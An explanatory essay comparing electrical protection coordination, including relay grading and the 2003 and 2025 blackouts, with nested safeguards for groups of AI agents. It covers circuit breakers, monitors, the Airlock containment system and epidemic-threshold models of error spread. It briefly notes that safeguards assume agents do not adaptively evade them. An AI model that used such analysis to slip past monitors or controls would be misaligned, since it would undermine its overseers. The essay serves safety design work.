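# Protection coordination and interacting AI agents: where the analogy breaks down

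## How relay grading isolates a fault, and the four conditions it relies on

Protection coordination is the part of electrical power engineering that determines which switch opens when a fault occurs on a network. If a cable fails under one street, only that street should lose power. Engineers achieve this by placing protective devices along every line and setting them so that the device nearest the fault acts first and those further away act only if it fails. This property is called selectivity, discrimination or selective coordination. *Breaker coordination*, a briefing from the equipment maker ABB, defines it as keeping the outage within the branch where the fault occurs.

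Some writers on AI safety now propose the same arrangement for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions through tools over many steps. Agents increasingly work in groups, passing each other messages and files and acting on the outside world, so one agent's mistake can end up in the work of many. Halting the whole group stops the mistake but also discards all the sound work, while halting only the agent at fault may come too late for agents that have already used its output. Electrical engineers have had a good answer to a very similar problem for generations, and whether it works for agents depends on what makes it work on the grid.

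### Relays, breakers and backup

A fault on the grid is typically a short circuit, in which a current many times larger than normal flows between conductors, for example because a fallen branch has bridged them. A relay measures the current at its own position and, if the current is too high, trips (opens) a breaker, the heavy switch it controls. The longer a fault lasts, the worse the heating, the damage and the voltage dip for customers on healthy lines, as ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* explains. Reno and Blakely write in *AI-Based Protective Relays for Electric Grid Resiliency*, a report summary from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, that detecting and removing a fault generally takes under 0.25 seconds.

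Each relay has a protection zone, the stretch of network it is responsible for disconnecting. In the ideal described by *Nested Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Protective Relays in Power Distribution Systems* (2019), a relay trips at once for a fault in its own zone. It also acts as a backup for the next zone downstream, tripping for a fault there only if that zone's relay has failed. The same paper points out that this is difficult because a relay has only local measurements of voltage and current. It has no direct information about where the fault is or what the neighbouring relay has done.

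Engineers solve this with a delay. When a fault occurs, every relay between the source and the fault starts a timer, and the backup's timer is set longer. If the nearer breaker opens, the fault current stops and the backup resets before its timer runs out. If the current is still flowing when the timer runs out, the nearer safeguard must have failed, and the backup trips. The relays exchange no messages, because the disappearance of the current is the only signal the backup needs.

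The grading margin is the extra time that the backup relay waits. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a chapter of its guide to network protection, warns that without enough margin, more than one relay will operate for the same fault. This is a non-selective trip, and some customers lose their supply unnecessarily because it disconnects healthy parts of the network that a relay nearer the fault could have spared. It also makes the fault harder for the repair crew to locate, because a selective trip would have pointed to the faulty section.

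### Three relays on one feeder

A radial feeder is a line with a source at one end and only one path from that source to each point along it. Suppose a feeder has three relays in series, each at the start of its own section, with A next to the source, then B, then C farthest out. The simplest scheme gives each relay a fixed delay, for example 0.15 seconds for C, 0.45 for B and 0.75 for A. The relays then trip in the right order but, as Schneider Electric notes, the longest delay applies to faults closest to the source, where the current is highest and does the most damage.

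Inverse-time relays soften that drawback by tripping faster when the current is larger. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines several such curves, and the most common, the standard inverse, is

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

where t is the operating time in seconds, I is the fault current, Is is the pickup current (the level at which the relay starts to respond) and TMS is the time multiplier, a setting that stretches or shrinks the whole curve. At ten times the pickup current the fraction comes to 2.97, at five times to 4.28 and at two and a half times to 7.57. A relay with a multiplier of 0.1 would therefore take about 0.3, 0.43 and 0.76 seconds.

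Let the largest possible fault current be 2,000 amperes just beyond C and 4,000 just beyond B. The current is smaller at C because every metre of cable adds impedance, the opposition to current. Let the pickups be 200 amperes for C, 400 for B and 800 for A, and the grading margin 0.3 seconds.

The engineer starts with C, at the far end. No relay lies beyond it, so it gets a low multiplier of 0.05. Its worst fault is ten times its pickup current, and it trips after 0.05 × 2.97 = 0.149 seconds. B must take 0.3 seconds longer for the same fault, or 0.449 seconds. At 2,000 amperes B carries five times its pickup current, so its multiplier has to be 0.449 / 4.28 = 0.105. The engineer then repeats the step for A, using the worst fault in B's zone. B trips in 0.105 × 2.97 = 0.312 seconds for that fault, so A must take 0.612 seconds. A carries five times its pickup current, so its multiplier has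 to be 0.612 / 4.28 = 0.143.

| Relay | Pickup | Time multiplier | Trip time, fault just beyond C (2,000 A) | Trip time, fault just beyond B (4,000 A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 200 A | 0.05 | 0.15 s | carries no fault current |
| B | 400 A | 0.105 | 0.45 s | 0.31 s |
| A | 800 A | 0.143 | 1.08 s | 0.61 s |

When a fault occurs beyond C, all three relays start timing. C trips at 0.15 seconds, its breaker cuts the current, and the other two relays reset. Only the customers beyond C lose their supply. If C's breaker sticks, B trips at 0.45 seconds and also disconnects the healthy section between B and C. If B fails too, A trips at 1.08 seconds and the whole feeder loses supply. Each failure prolongs the fault and disconnects one more healthy section. B's trip is still correct when C's breaker sticks, because nothing closer to the fault could clear it. The trip would be non-selective if C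 had cleared the fault and B had tripped anyway. This could easily happen if B's multiplier were set to 0.06, because its trip time would then be only about 0.11 seconds after C's.

The inverse curve shortens trip times for faults near the source. If a fault just beyond A drew 8,000 amperes, A would trip in 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds under the fixed delays. Even so, only C trips within the quarter of a second that Reno and Blakely give as the general requirement, because grading by time achieves selectivity by delaying the other relays.

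The 0.3 seconds allows for the time the breaker takes to interrupt the current, timing errors in both relays, measuring errors in the instruments that feed them, and the possibility that a relay runs on briefly after the current has gone. For modern relays with fixed delays, ABB's example allows 50 milliseconds for the timing tolerances of the two relays, 50 for the breaker, 30 for the last stretch of the backup's count, when it can no longer cancel its trip, and 20 for safety, a total of 150 milliseconds. For a pair of inverse-time relays, where an error in measuring the current also becomes an error in time, ABB's example needs 360. Schneider Electric gives 0.4 seconds as typical for old electromechanical relays and 0.3 for digital ones. An engineer can set an upper limit on each item from a standard or a data sheet, and without those limits nobody could say how long a backup should wait.

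### The four conditions

Engineers make all the judgements in this procedure before a fault occurs, and those judgements hold only if the network and the fault meet four conditions.

There must be a single path from the source to the fault. Current flows through A, B and C to reach a fault beyond C, and through A and B to reach a fault between B and C. The relays are therefore in the same order for every fault, so one set of delays works for all of them. This is why ABB calls time grading "best suited for radial networks". A meshed network has several paths and often loops, so a relay that is upstream of its neighbour for one fault can be downstream of it for another. Engineers then have to add relays that respond to the direction of the current as well as its size.

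The fault must also produce a large physical signal that shows where it is. Schneider Electric's rule is that the pickup current must be above the largest normal load and no higher than the smallest expected fault current, which is possible only if that fault current exceeds that load. In the example, C picks up at 200 amperes and its worst fault draws 2,000 amperes.

Current indicates a fault's location more clearly in some layouts than in others. Schneider Electric describes an 11-kilovolt cable that feeds a transformer. A fault at the end of the cable draws about 8,300 amperes, or 5,250 when the source is weak, while a fault on the far side of the transformer draws about 2,200. A relay set to 2,860 amperes can distinguish the two without a delay. Where two cables meet at a breaker, faults a few metres apart on either side of it differ in current by roughly 0.1%. No relay can distinguish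 them by current alone, so time delays are also needed. Time grading still depends on the current, because the backup relay resets only if the fault current stops promptly once the fault is gone.

Relay settings come from a study done in advance, so grading relies on the network staying as it was when studied. Schneider Electric's list of the data needed for such a study includes a diagram of the system and its devices, the impedance of every transformer, machine and feeder, the largest and smallest fault currents through each device, the largest loads and the starting currents of motors. Engineers look for the extremes because each setting must work under all of them. *Efficient Extreme Operating Condition Search for Online Relay Setting Calculation* (2025) treats finding these extremes as a search problem for instantaneous relays, which trip without delay. Each must be set slightly above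 the highest current that a fault at the far end of the line could draw under any operating condition.

If the network drifts outside the studied range, the grading can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the source in the feeder above weakens until a fault beyond C draws only 700 amperes. C still trips in 0.28 seconds, and B would trip after 1.3 seconds if C failed. But A, with a pickup of 800 amperes, would never start timing, so the feeder has lost its last backup even though every relay is working correctly. Schneider Electric gives a more severe example, in which a relay set to 8,800 amperes for a strong source protects no part of its cable when the source is weak, because even a fault close to the relay then draws no more than 6,800 amperes. *Coordinated power system protection using machine learning*, a research project at the German university FAU, starts from the problem that fixed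 settings have trouble keeping protection both selective and fast as renewable and decentralised generation spreads.

Finally, the fault must not respond to the relay settings. The current in a short circuit equals the driving voltage divided by the impedance in its path. In Schneider Electric's example, that is 6,350 volts over 0.725 ohms, or about 8,800 amperes. The calculation doesn't include any relay's pickup or multiplier, so publishing every setting on the network would not change the faults. It would not, for example, make a damaged cable more likely to carry 190 amperes and stay under C's pickup.

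Many faults clear once a trip cuts the current, so utilities install reclosers, which open and then close again. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes how a recloser first operates fast to clear a temporary fault, then switches to a slow mode that gives downstream devices time to act. These faults respond to the loss of power, not to where anyone set the threshold. A disturbance is adaptive if its source changes its behaviour in response to the safeguard, and adversarial if its source sets out to defeat the safeguard. A short circuit is neither, so it is easy to forget that grading relies on this condition.

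### The analogy with AI agents

Software engineers borrowed the term "circuit breaker", but only part of the idea. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits the programmer Michael Nygard with popularising the pattern. A program that depends on a remote service wraps its calls in code that counts failures. In Fowler's sample code, the wrapper opens after five failures, and every further call returns an error at once without reaching the service. After a pause, the wrapper lets one trial call through and closes again if the call succeeds. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes the wrapper's states as ones that "mimic the functionality of an electrical circuit breaker". The wrapper resembles a single breaker. It keeps a caller from waiting on a dead service and avoids adding load to a struggling one, but Fowler does not discuss the order in which several breakers in series should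 open.

Two undated, self-published texts by a body called the Stability Engineering Institute make the full analogy, including coordination. *Progressive Cognitive Circuit Breakers* begins with a lamp that shorts in a bedroom without blacking out the city. It names selective coordination as the reason and proposes it as a cornerstone for AI systems: "Larger protective systems intervene only when local containment fails." It matches levels of the grid to levels of AI deployment, so that appliance protection corresponds to one agent, a room breaker to a group of agents, and so on through the enterprise up to a national system. A companion piece, *Progressive Cognitive Circuit Breaker*, summarizes the principle as "preserve the whole by isolating the smallest possible part".

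As a statement of the aim this is accurate. The machinery is missing. Where a relay measures current, the Institute's breakers would trip on ten quantities at once, among them "Cognitive Velocity" and "Coupling Density", for which it offers neither units nor trip values. It also gives no waiting time, so a wider breaker has no defined moment at which to conclude that the narrower one has failed. Neither text reports a test. In plainer vocabulary the mapping looks like this:

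| On the grid | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Fault: a short circuit | An agent acting on a false or harmful premise |
| Fault current | Whatever a monitor can measure: failed deliveries, unusual messages, attempts to exceed a permission |
| Relay and breaker | The monitor, and the control that pauses an agent or withdraws a permission |
| Protection zone | The agents and permissions that one safeguard can stop |
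| Backup | A wider safeguard, on the team, the platform or the organisation, that acts if the narrower one fails |
| Grading margin | The time that the wider safeguard waits for the narrower one to finish |

Nested safeguards for agents already exist. Microsoft's developer tutorial *Kill switch and rate limiting* combines a switch that terminates one agent, limits on how often each agent may act at its level of privilege, and limits on the service as a whole. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about economies of interacting agents, proposes similar layers on a larger scale. It uses market terms to argue for tiered circuit breakers that range from localised limits to a system-wide pause. Its general argument for layers is defence in depth, meaning that if the layers' weaknesses are largely uncorrelated, another layer will probably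 stop a failure that gets past one. This is a sound reason for having several safeguards, but it does not settle which should act first, and selectivity depends on that order.

*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) proposes four layers of breakers for AI agents. One marks an agent as unavailable after three consecutive failed deliveries, and another pauses work when the system reaches a critical state, until a human intervenes. The stated goal is the "minimum blast radius", which is equivalent to selectivity. Yet the layers operate independently, so a wider breaker never waits for a narrower one or assumes that it has dealt with the problem. The motive is reasonable, since a breaker that has failed unnoticed then does not delay the others. On the feeder, though, the same rule would mean setting the margin to zero, and any disturbance that crossed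 two thresholds would trip two breakers, even if the nearer one had worked properly.

The other extreme is a single central breaker. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that practical designs often let agents work decentrally but keep centralised "circuit breakers" for safety, and warns that stronger central control may introduce single points of failure. A feeder protected only by relay A would have the same weakness, and every fault would cut power to the whole feeder.

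People have worked out the zone more concretely than any other part of the analogy. On a feeder, a zone is a stretch of cable. Among agents, its boundary often depends on who has the authority to stop whom. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by that authority in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can act on all of them. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, no single organisation can act on all the agents, and on the open internet there is no central authority. A zone in this sense ends where an organisation's authority ends, whatever the agents outside it are doing.

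Within one organisation, a zone can follow the dependencies between agents. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates 17 agents arranged by who relies on whose output, and marks one as failed. Its breaker rule then uses only the agents' positions in this arrangement to block the six that depend on the failed one, directly or through others, and leaves the other ten running. A tripped breaker on a radial feeder likewise cuts off everything downstream along with the faulty section.

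*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working selective safeguard. In its system, permissions pass down a tree of agents, and an agent that delegates a task can pass on only a subset of its own permissions. Agents in different branches read the same files and messages, so the system also logs which agents have read what. When an alert flags a faulty output, the system uses the log to trace where it went and stops only the agents, or only the actions, that the output has reached.

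Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Cancelling the flagged agent prevented all further faulty actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything did so in all 42 but saved none of the healthy work at risk. Airlock's two modes also did so in all 42, and kept a median of 83% and 100% of that work. The experimenters triggered the alerts using their own knowledge of the fault, so these comparisons measure how well the system isolates a fault whose origin it has already been given, whereas a relay has to find the fault itself. Airlock also relies on the last of the four conditions, which Zhan and colleagues state explicitly. Its threat model covers faults and misbehaving agents that do not adaptively evade its controls.

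## What power engineering found when the conditions failed on the grid

Few grids today meet all four conditions. Utilities build loops so that one damaged cable does not cut anyone off, solar panels and batteries feed in power at points that once only consumed it, and operators rearrange the network from day to day. ABB concludes that simple overcurrent relays can no longer protect such networks. Engineers have mostly kept selectivity by using relays that measure something more informative than the size of a current. But official inquiries into two very large blackouts, in 2003 and 2025, found that protection also disconnected lines and generators that had no fault.

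### Loops

Thomas, Burich and colleagues (2015), in *Case Study*, describe a looped network that American Electric Power, a US utility, uses to supply 39 city blocks. Substation A takes power from the wider grid. Three parallel circuits run from A to substation B and three more from A to substation C, and a tie circuit between B and C closes the loop. If one circuit fails, power still reaches every customer by another route.

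Fixed time delays cannot protect a loop like this. In a simplified version of the network, three lines, AB, BC and CA, form a ring with a relay at both ends of each line. Substation B has two relays, one guarding AB and the other guarding BC. When a fault occurs on AB, some of the fault current reaches B through C and passes through both relays there. The AB relay has to trip first, or B also loses its healthy line. When a fault occurs on BC, current from A passes through the same two relays in the opposite direction, and the BC relay has to trip first. Fixed delays cannot meet both requirements, because each relay would have to be faster than the other.

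Directional relays remove this contradiction. A directional relay uses the voltage at its substation as a reference to determine which way the fault current is flowing, and responds only if the fault lies in the direction of the line it guards. The six relays then form two groups of three, one for each direction around the ring, and engineers can grade each group like a radial feeder. In the direction from A through B to C, the relay at A waits longest and the relay at C least. Thomas and colleagues give the same order for the real network.

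This works only because all the power enters at A. If a power station connects at C, a fault on AB also draws current from C to A and on towards B, so the relay at C is behind the relay at A and must wait longer. But the relay at A already has to wait longer than the relay at B, and the relay at B longer than the relay at C. Together, these requirements mean the relay at C must be slower than itself, which is impossible with any set of fixed delays.

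Inverse-time curves can resolve the circular requirement that each relay be slower than the next, because an inverse-time relay's delay falls as the current rises. Suppose the three relays have identical settings, with a time multiplier of 0.1, and a fault just beyond any one of them sends ten times the pickup current through that relay. The relay behind it carries only the current that came round the ring, which is two and a half times pickup. On the standard inverse curve, the nearer relay trips after 0.3 seconds and the one behind it would take 0.76 seconds. Each relay is therefore faster than its neighbour for a fault on its own line and slower for a fault on the next one.

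The method needs a large difference between the two currents, and on a loop this difference depends on where the fault is. In the network that Thomas and colleagues studied, a fault right next to substation A sends no current through the relay at the far end of the same circuit. Current flows round the loop to the far relay only after the breaker at A opens, so the two ends have to clear the fault one after the other.

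The utility's older overcurrent relays eventually failed to trip selectively. One conductor of a circuit between A and B short-circuited to ground. Only the breakers at the two ends of that circuit should have opened, and no customer would then have lost power. Instead, the relays at A tripped all three circuits to B and a relay at C tripped the tie circuit, which left substation B with no supply.

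The utility responded by laying optical fibre between the substations so that the relays at the two ends of each circuit could exchange signals. In a permissive scheme, each relay signals the other when it detects a fault ahead. A fault beyond either end of the circuit lies behind one of the relays, so if both detect a fault ahead, it is on the circuit and they can trip immediately. The far relay cannot detect faults near A, so the engineers had to relax this rule. On their network, the relays can trip when only one of them detects a fault ahead, provided that neither detects it behind. The engineers also kept inverse-time settings as backup, because losing a single fibre cable could disable every circuit's channel simultaneously.

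Distance protection needs no communication channel. The relay divides the voltage at its position by the current to get the impedance of the line between itself and the fault, and this impedance increases with length. If a fault occurs halfway along a 10-ohm line, a strong source might drive 8,000 amperes into it and a weak one 3,000. The voltage at the relay would be 40,000 volts in the first case and 15,000 in the second, so the relay would calculate 5 ohms in both. ABB names this near-independence from the state of the source as the method's main advantage.

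The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the usual three zones of a distance relay. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and waits briefly. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and waits one to two seconds, as a backup for more distant relays and breakers. Zone 1 stops short of the full line because the measurement is never exact. ABB lists fault resistance, load, parallel lines and errors in the line data among the disturbing influences. A fault near the far end of the line therefore falls in zone 2 of one relay but in zone 1 of the relay at the other end, which trips at once. A fault just past the end falls in zone 1 of the next line's relay, which trips before the zone 2 delay runs out.

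Differential protection compares the currents at the two ends of a line. It relies on Kirchhoff's current law: because electric charge is conserved, whatever flows into a healthy line must flow out of it. If 400 amperes enter and 400 leave, the line has no fault. If only 250 leave, the other 150 are escaping somewhere along the line. An overcurrent relay cannot detect those 150 amperes because they are smaller than the load. The comparison works regardless of the number of sources on the network, the direction of the power or the shape of the loops, because none of these changes the balance between the two ends. No such conservation law applies to messages between AI agents, since an agent can pass a false claim to ten others and still hold it.

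This method needs synchronised measurements as well as a channel, because the relays have to compare currents measured at the same instant. The measuring instruments can also saturate and under-record a very large current, and the resulting mismatch looks like a leak. Thomas and colleagues faced this problem when protecting the substations' busbars (the conductors where the circuits meet), so they used differential relays that allow for a larger mismatch when the currents passing through are larger.

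| Method | What the relays measure | What else the method needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional overcurrent | Current, and its direction relative to the voltage | Time delays graded each way round the loop | Fixed delays fail if power enters the loop at more than one point |
| Distance | Voltage and current at one end | The known impedance of the line | A heavy load at low voltage can resemble a distant fault |
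| Permissive scheme | Whether the fault lies ahead or behind, at both ends | A communication channel | Falls back on slower time delays if the channel fails |
| Differential | Current at both ends | A channel and synchronised measurements | Detects nothing outside its own zone, so it gives no backup to its neighbours |

### Faults that draw little current

A rotating generator can drive several times its normal current into a short circuit. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, whose transistors overheat if they carry too much current, so inverter controls limit it. *PyProD* (Wu, Kalathil and colleagues, 2021) points out that this greatly reduces the current that inverters feed into a fault and makes the fault harder for overcurrent relays and fuses to detect.

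*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Protection in DER-Rich Distribution Grids* (Wu, Kalathil and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect in a small model of one feeder, with a substation at the start, a load at the end, and between them a generator whose current is limited to imitate an inverter. An overcurrent relay usually needs a fault current at least two to three times the largest normal current. The table gives the fault current at the substation as a multiple of the load current, for different fault impedances and amounts of local generation.

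| Fault impedance | No local generation | 25% of load | 50% of load | 75% of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ohms | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.91 | 3.96 |
| 1 ohm | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| 5 ohms | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

A near-perfect short circuit is easy to detect with any amount of local generation. Faults with some impedance of their own, such as a conductor lying on dry ground, are harder to detect. A 1-ohm fault is just detectable on a feeder without local generation, but the current at the substation relay falls below the pickup threshold as local generation grows. A 5-ohm fault is too weak to detect even without local generation. With local generation at 75% of the load, the relay measures less current during a 5-ohm fault than the feeder's full load would draw without the generator. Engineers cannot simply lower the threshold, because on a solar feeder the panels stop at night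 and the relay must then let the full load through.

Local generation also disturbs the grading between devices. Inverse-time grading on a radial feeder assumes that every device between the source and the fault carries the same current. If a generator is connected partway along the feeder, a fuse beyond it carries fault current from both the generator and the substation, while the recloser at the substation carries only the substation's share. Because each device's operating time depends on its current, the margin between them is no longer the one engineers calculated.

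Wu and colleagues built the model to argue for their own relay, which uses a neural network. The network learns from many simulated faults to recognise the pattern of the current before and after a fault, instead of comparing the size of the current with a threshold. The relay uses only local measurements, and in simulations on a standard 34-node test feeder it failed less often and responded faster than conventional overcurrent relays. Where a communication channel is available, differential protection is the better-established solution, because an imbalance between the currents at the two ends of the protected section can reveal a fault current much smaller than the load current.

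### Networks that change after the study

The solar feeder above needs a low threshold by day and a high one by night. Many digital relays can store several groups of settings and switch between them, for example when a breaker elsewhere on the network opens. This keeps the grading correct for every state that engineers have studied, but the relay depends on the signal that selects the group. If that signal is wrong or late, the relay uses settings that don't match the current state of the network. Some relays can adjust without an outside signal. ABB describes a type of distance relay whose zone changes size with the source impedance during the fault, which allows for more resistance in the fault itself.

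Neither approach helps when the network reaches a state that the settings did not allow for. This happened in northeast Ohio on 14 August 2003. From 15:05 local time, high-voltage lines began to trip, at first because they had sagged into untrimmed trees. The relays correctly cleared these real faults, but each lost line shifted more power on to the remaining ones. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped the 345-kilovolt line between Sammis and Star, which had no fault.

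The line was carrying more than its emergency rating and the voltage had dropped. A distance relay divides voltage by current, and a lower result indicates a closer fault, so both changes made a fault appear closer. If the current doubles and the voltage falls by a tenth, the result drops to 45% of its earlier value. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the relay could no longer distinguish an exceptionally heavy load from a distant fault, and that it had operated as its designers intended.

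The zone 3 delay did not help, because an overload involves no fault for a nearer relay to clear. A longer delay would only have postponed the trip.

Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:39, relays of this kind tripped thirteen more important lines in Ohio and Michigan. Several were zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach as far as zone 3 and to trip without deliberate delay. With the western routes cut, power for Detroit and Cleveland surged around the other side of Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. The blackout covered an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load.

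The task force found that the relays greatly expanded the blackout and made it spread faster, though they did not cause it. Without those trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. One line in the area had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal load. The investigators thought that even 15 minutes might have been enough for operators to see the problem and deliberately disconnect some customers. They admitted that no model could predict how long each line would have lasted, so the figure of 20 to 30 minutes is a well-informed estimate.

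Their modelling also indicated that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage might have relieved the lines by 16:09 if anyone had installed it in northeast Ohio. Load shedding reduces the demand behind an overload, whereas a line relay can only remove another line. The separate report by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, adds an organisational cause. The companies involved had not consistently shared their planning studies, design assumptions and equipment ratings, so one company could base its settings on a network that differed from the one its neighbours were running.

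### Trips that add to the disturbance

A breaker ends a short circuit by disconnecting it, but tripping an overloaded line doesn't end the overload, because the line's power moves to neighbouring lines. The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 involved an even stronger feedback, in which high voltage caused disconnections and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

Voltage on a transmission grid depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. A generator that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they delivered, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

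ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, identifies three major trips in its briefing on the official inquiry, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The grid lost 355 megawatts near Granada at 12:32:57, 727 near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 across five provinces a second later, a total of 2,010 megawatts. Two seconds after the third trip, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the load lost at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, which was all the demand in both mainland systems and nearly sixteen times the total lost in the three trips.

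The relays behind these trips protected individual plants from overvoltage, and many were poorly set. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, some thresholds were below the limits in the rules, so plants disconnected too early. Some relays tripped instantly, with no delay to let a short spike pass.

Even correct settings left little margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts in transient conditions, while the limit in most of Europe is 420. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Generators need a gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which they can disconnect, just as an overcurrent relay needs one between load and fault current, but for some Spanish generators that gap was zero.

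The first of the three trips also involved a measurement in the wrong place. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the relay at Granada acted on the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side of a transformer that connected several plants to the grid. The 400-kilovolt side, where the plants' network met the transmission grid, was at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit. Enlit, another trade publication, reports that the panel was concerned about thresholds measured away from the connection point.

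Backup protection did not stop the collapse either. Both countries had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when generation falls short, and Power Magazine reports that these worked as designed. But they respond to falling frequency, and this disturbance began with rising voltage. By the time the frequency fell, the cascade was already under way.

Relay settings alone do not explain the blackout, for which the panel found no single cause. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but many of the shunt reactors that might have supplied them had to be switched manually, which was too slow. EPRI, a power industry research institute, regards Spain's earlier disconnections from overvoltage as symptoms of a wider problem with voltage control. Still, time grading would not have solved the problem, because each trip made the disturbance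 larger for every relay still waiting.

The voltage in Spain rose because plants disconnected, and it would have risen the same way even if nobody had known their thresholds. The fourth condition held in the sense that the disturbance did not depend on the settings until a trip occurred. Deliberate attacks on protection equipment break the condition, because an intruder who can alter settings or measurements can trip healthy equipment or keep a real fault connected.

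### Where the 2003 cascade stopped

The task force found that the 2003 blackout spread through western Ohio and Michigan along the areas with the fewest transmission lines, where each line had to take a larger share of every surge. Denser networks with higher voltages, such as the 500-kilovolt system in the mid-Atlantic states, absorbed the swings and acted as a barrier. Surges also weakened with distance until they were too small to trip relays. This suggests that loops were not the main obstacle to selectivity, because the denser networks had more of them.

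Relays that had spread the outage in Ohio and Michigan also helped to limit it. Once enough lines had opened to cut the northeast off from the rest of the eastern grid, the disturbance could not spread further south or west. Within the isolated area, most of New England and the Canadian Maritimes kept their supply because they had enough generation to match their demand. The trips that isolated the area were not selective in the engineers' sense, because nobody had planned where the grid would split.

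A meshed network can still be selective. The American Electric Power network is a loop, and its engineers made it selective by measuring at both ends of every circuit. In Ohio, each zone 3 relay measured at one end and used that measurement to estimate the state of distant lines. At Granada, the relay measured on the wrong side of the transformer. Selectivity in a meshed grid requires a physical quantity that relays can measure at the boundary of each zone, and that changes in a recognisable way only when the fault is inside that zone.

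## Theory: when can a disturbance in a network be confined?

Messages between AI agents carry no physical sign of a fault, so any guarantee of confinement must come from the shape of the network, the number of faulty agents and the speed of the safeguards. Researchers have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly for viruses, faulty computers and large physical systems.

### Whether an error grows or dies out

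*Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) models a computer virus that spreads between linked machines. In each short time step, an infected machine infects each healthy neighbour with probability β and recovers with probability δ, after which it can catch the virus again. For AI agents, infection would mean acting on a false premise, and recovery would mean dropping it.

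They proved that the shape of the network affects the outcome through a single number, λ, the largest eigenvalue (or spectral radius) of the table that lists who can influence whom. This number measures how fast the possible routes for an error multiply with each further step. If five agents can all message each other, an error has 4 possible next steps from any agent, 16 routes of two steps and 64 of three, so λ is 4. The infection dies out if

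β × λ / δ < 1

and persists if the ratio is above 1. Below the threshold it fades exponentially, however many nodes it started with.

The proof treats the infections of a node's neighbours as independent, which is not strictly true, so Chakrabarti and colleagues checked the result by simulation on six networks, including a map of internet routing and one built from the emails of the energy company Enron. Each run started with every node infected and lasted 10,000 steps. The infection died out when the ratio was below 1 and survived when it was above 1. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to every standard model of spreading over two-way links, with a threshold that depends on λ and a constant specific to each model.

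The figures in this example are invented, though experiments on agent teams have since measured real ones. Suppose five agents can all message each other, and in each round of messages an error passes along any link with probability 0.4 and an agent drops the error with probability 0.05. The ratio is 0.4 × 4 / 0.05 = 32. To bring it below 1, a safeguard must stop more than 31 of every 32 transmissions, or about 97%. Connecting the same five agents differently lowers that share less than one might expect.

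| Arrangement of five agents | λ | Ratio | Share of transmissions to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 4 | 32 | 96.9% |
| One coordinator linked both ways to four workers | 2 | 16 | 93.8% |
| A line with two-way links | 1.73 | 13.9 | 92.8% |
| A chain with one-way links | 0 | 0 | none |

The share of transmissions the safeguard must stop also grows with the size of the team. For fifty fully linked agents, λ is 49 and that share is 99.7%.

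Better correction alone would not confine the error in the team of five. Even if every agent dropped the error after one round, each would first have passed it to 1.6 others on average. Chakrabarti and colleagues treat throttling, or rate limiting, as a cap on β. Here the cap would have to reduce 32 messages to one, which would stop most of the team's work as well as the error. A filter that blocks only the error would let the work continue, but it would have to catch the error 97% of the time.

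The threshold also affects how long a backup can wait, because the error shrinks during the wait if the network is below the threshold and grows if it is above. In the example, which is above the threshold, if one agent starts with the error, an average of 2.55 agents have it after one round and 4.04 after two. If a backup gave a nearer safeguard two rounds to finish, about one healthy agent would be left to protect.

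According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014), the true threshold is never lower than 1/λ but may be higher, so an outbreak will die out if the ratio is below 1 but will not necessarily last if it is above 1. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* covers nodes that can catch the infection only once. On a ring of such nodes, the expected outbreak has a fixed size however long the ring is, even with the ratio above 1, because the infection has to pass through every node in turn and eventually fails to do so.

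In the one-way chain in the last row of the table, A hands its work to B, B to C and so on, and nothing flows back. No route is longer than four steps, so λ is 0, as it is for any one-way network without loops. The error is certain to disappear eventually, whatever the value of β.

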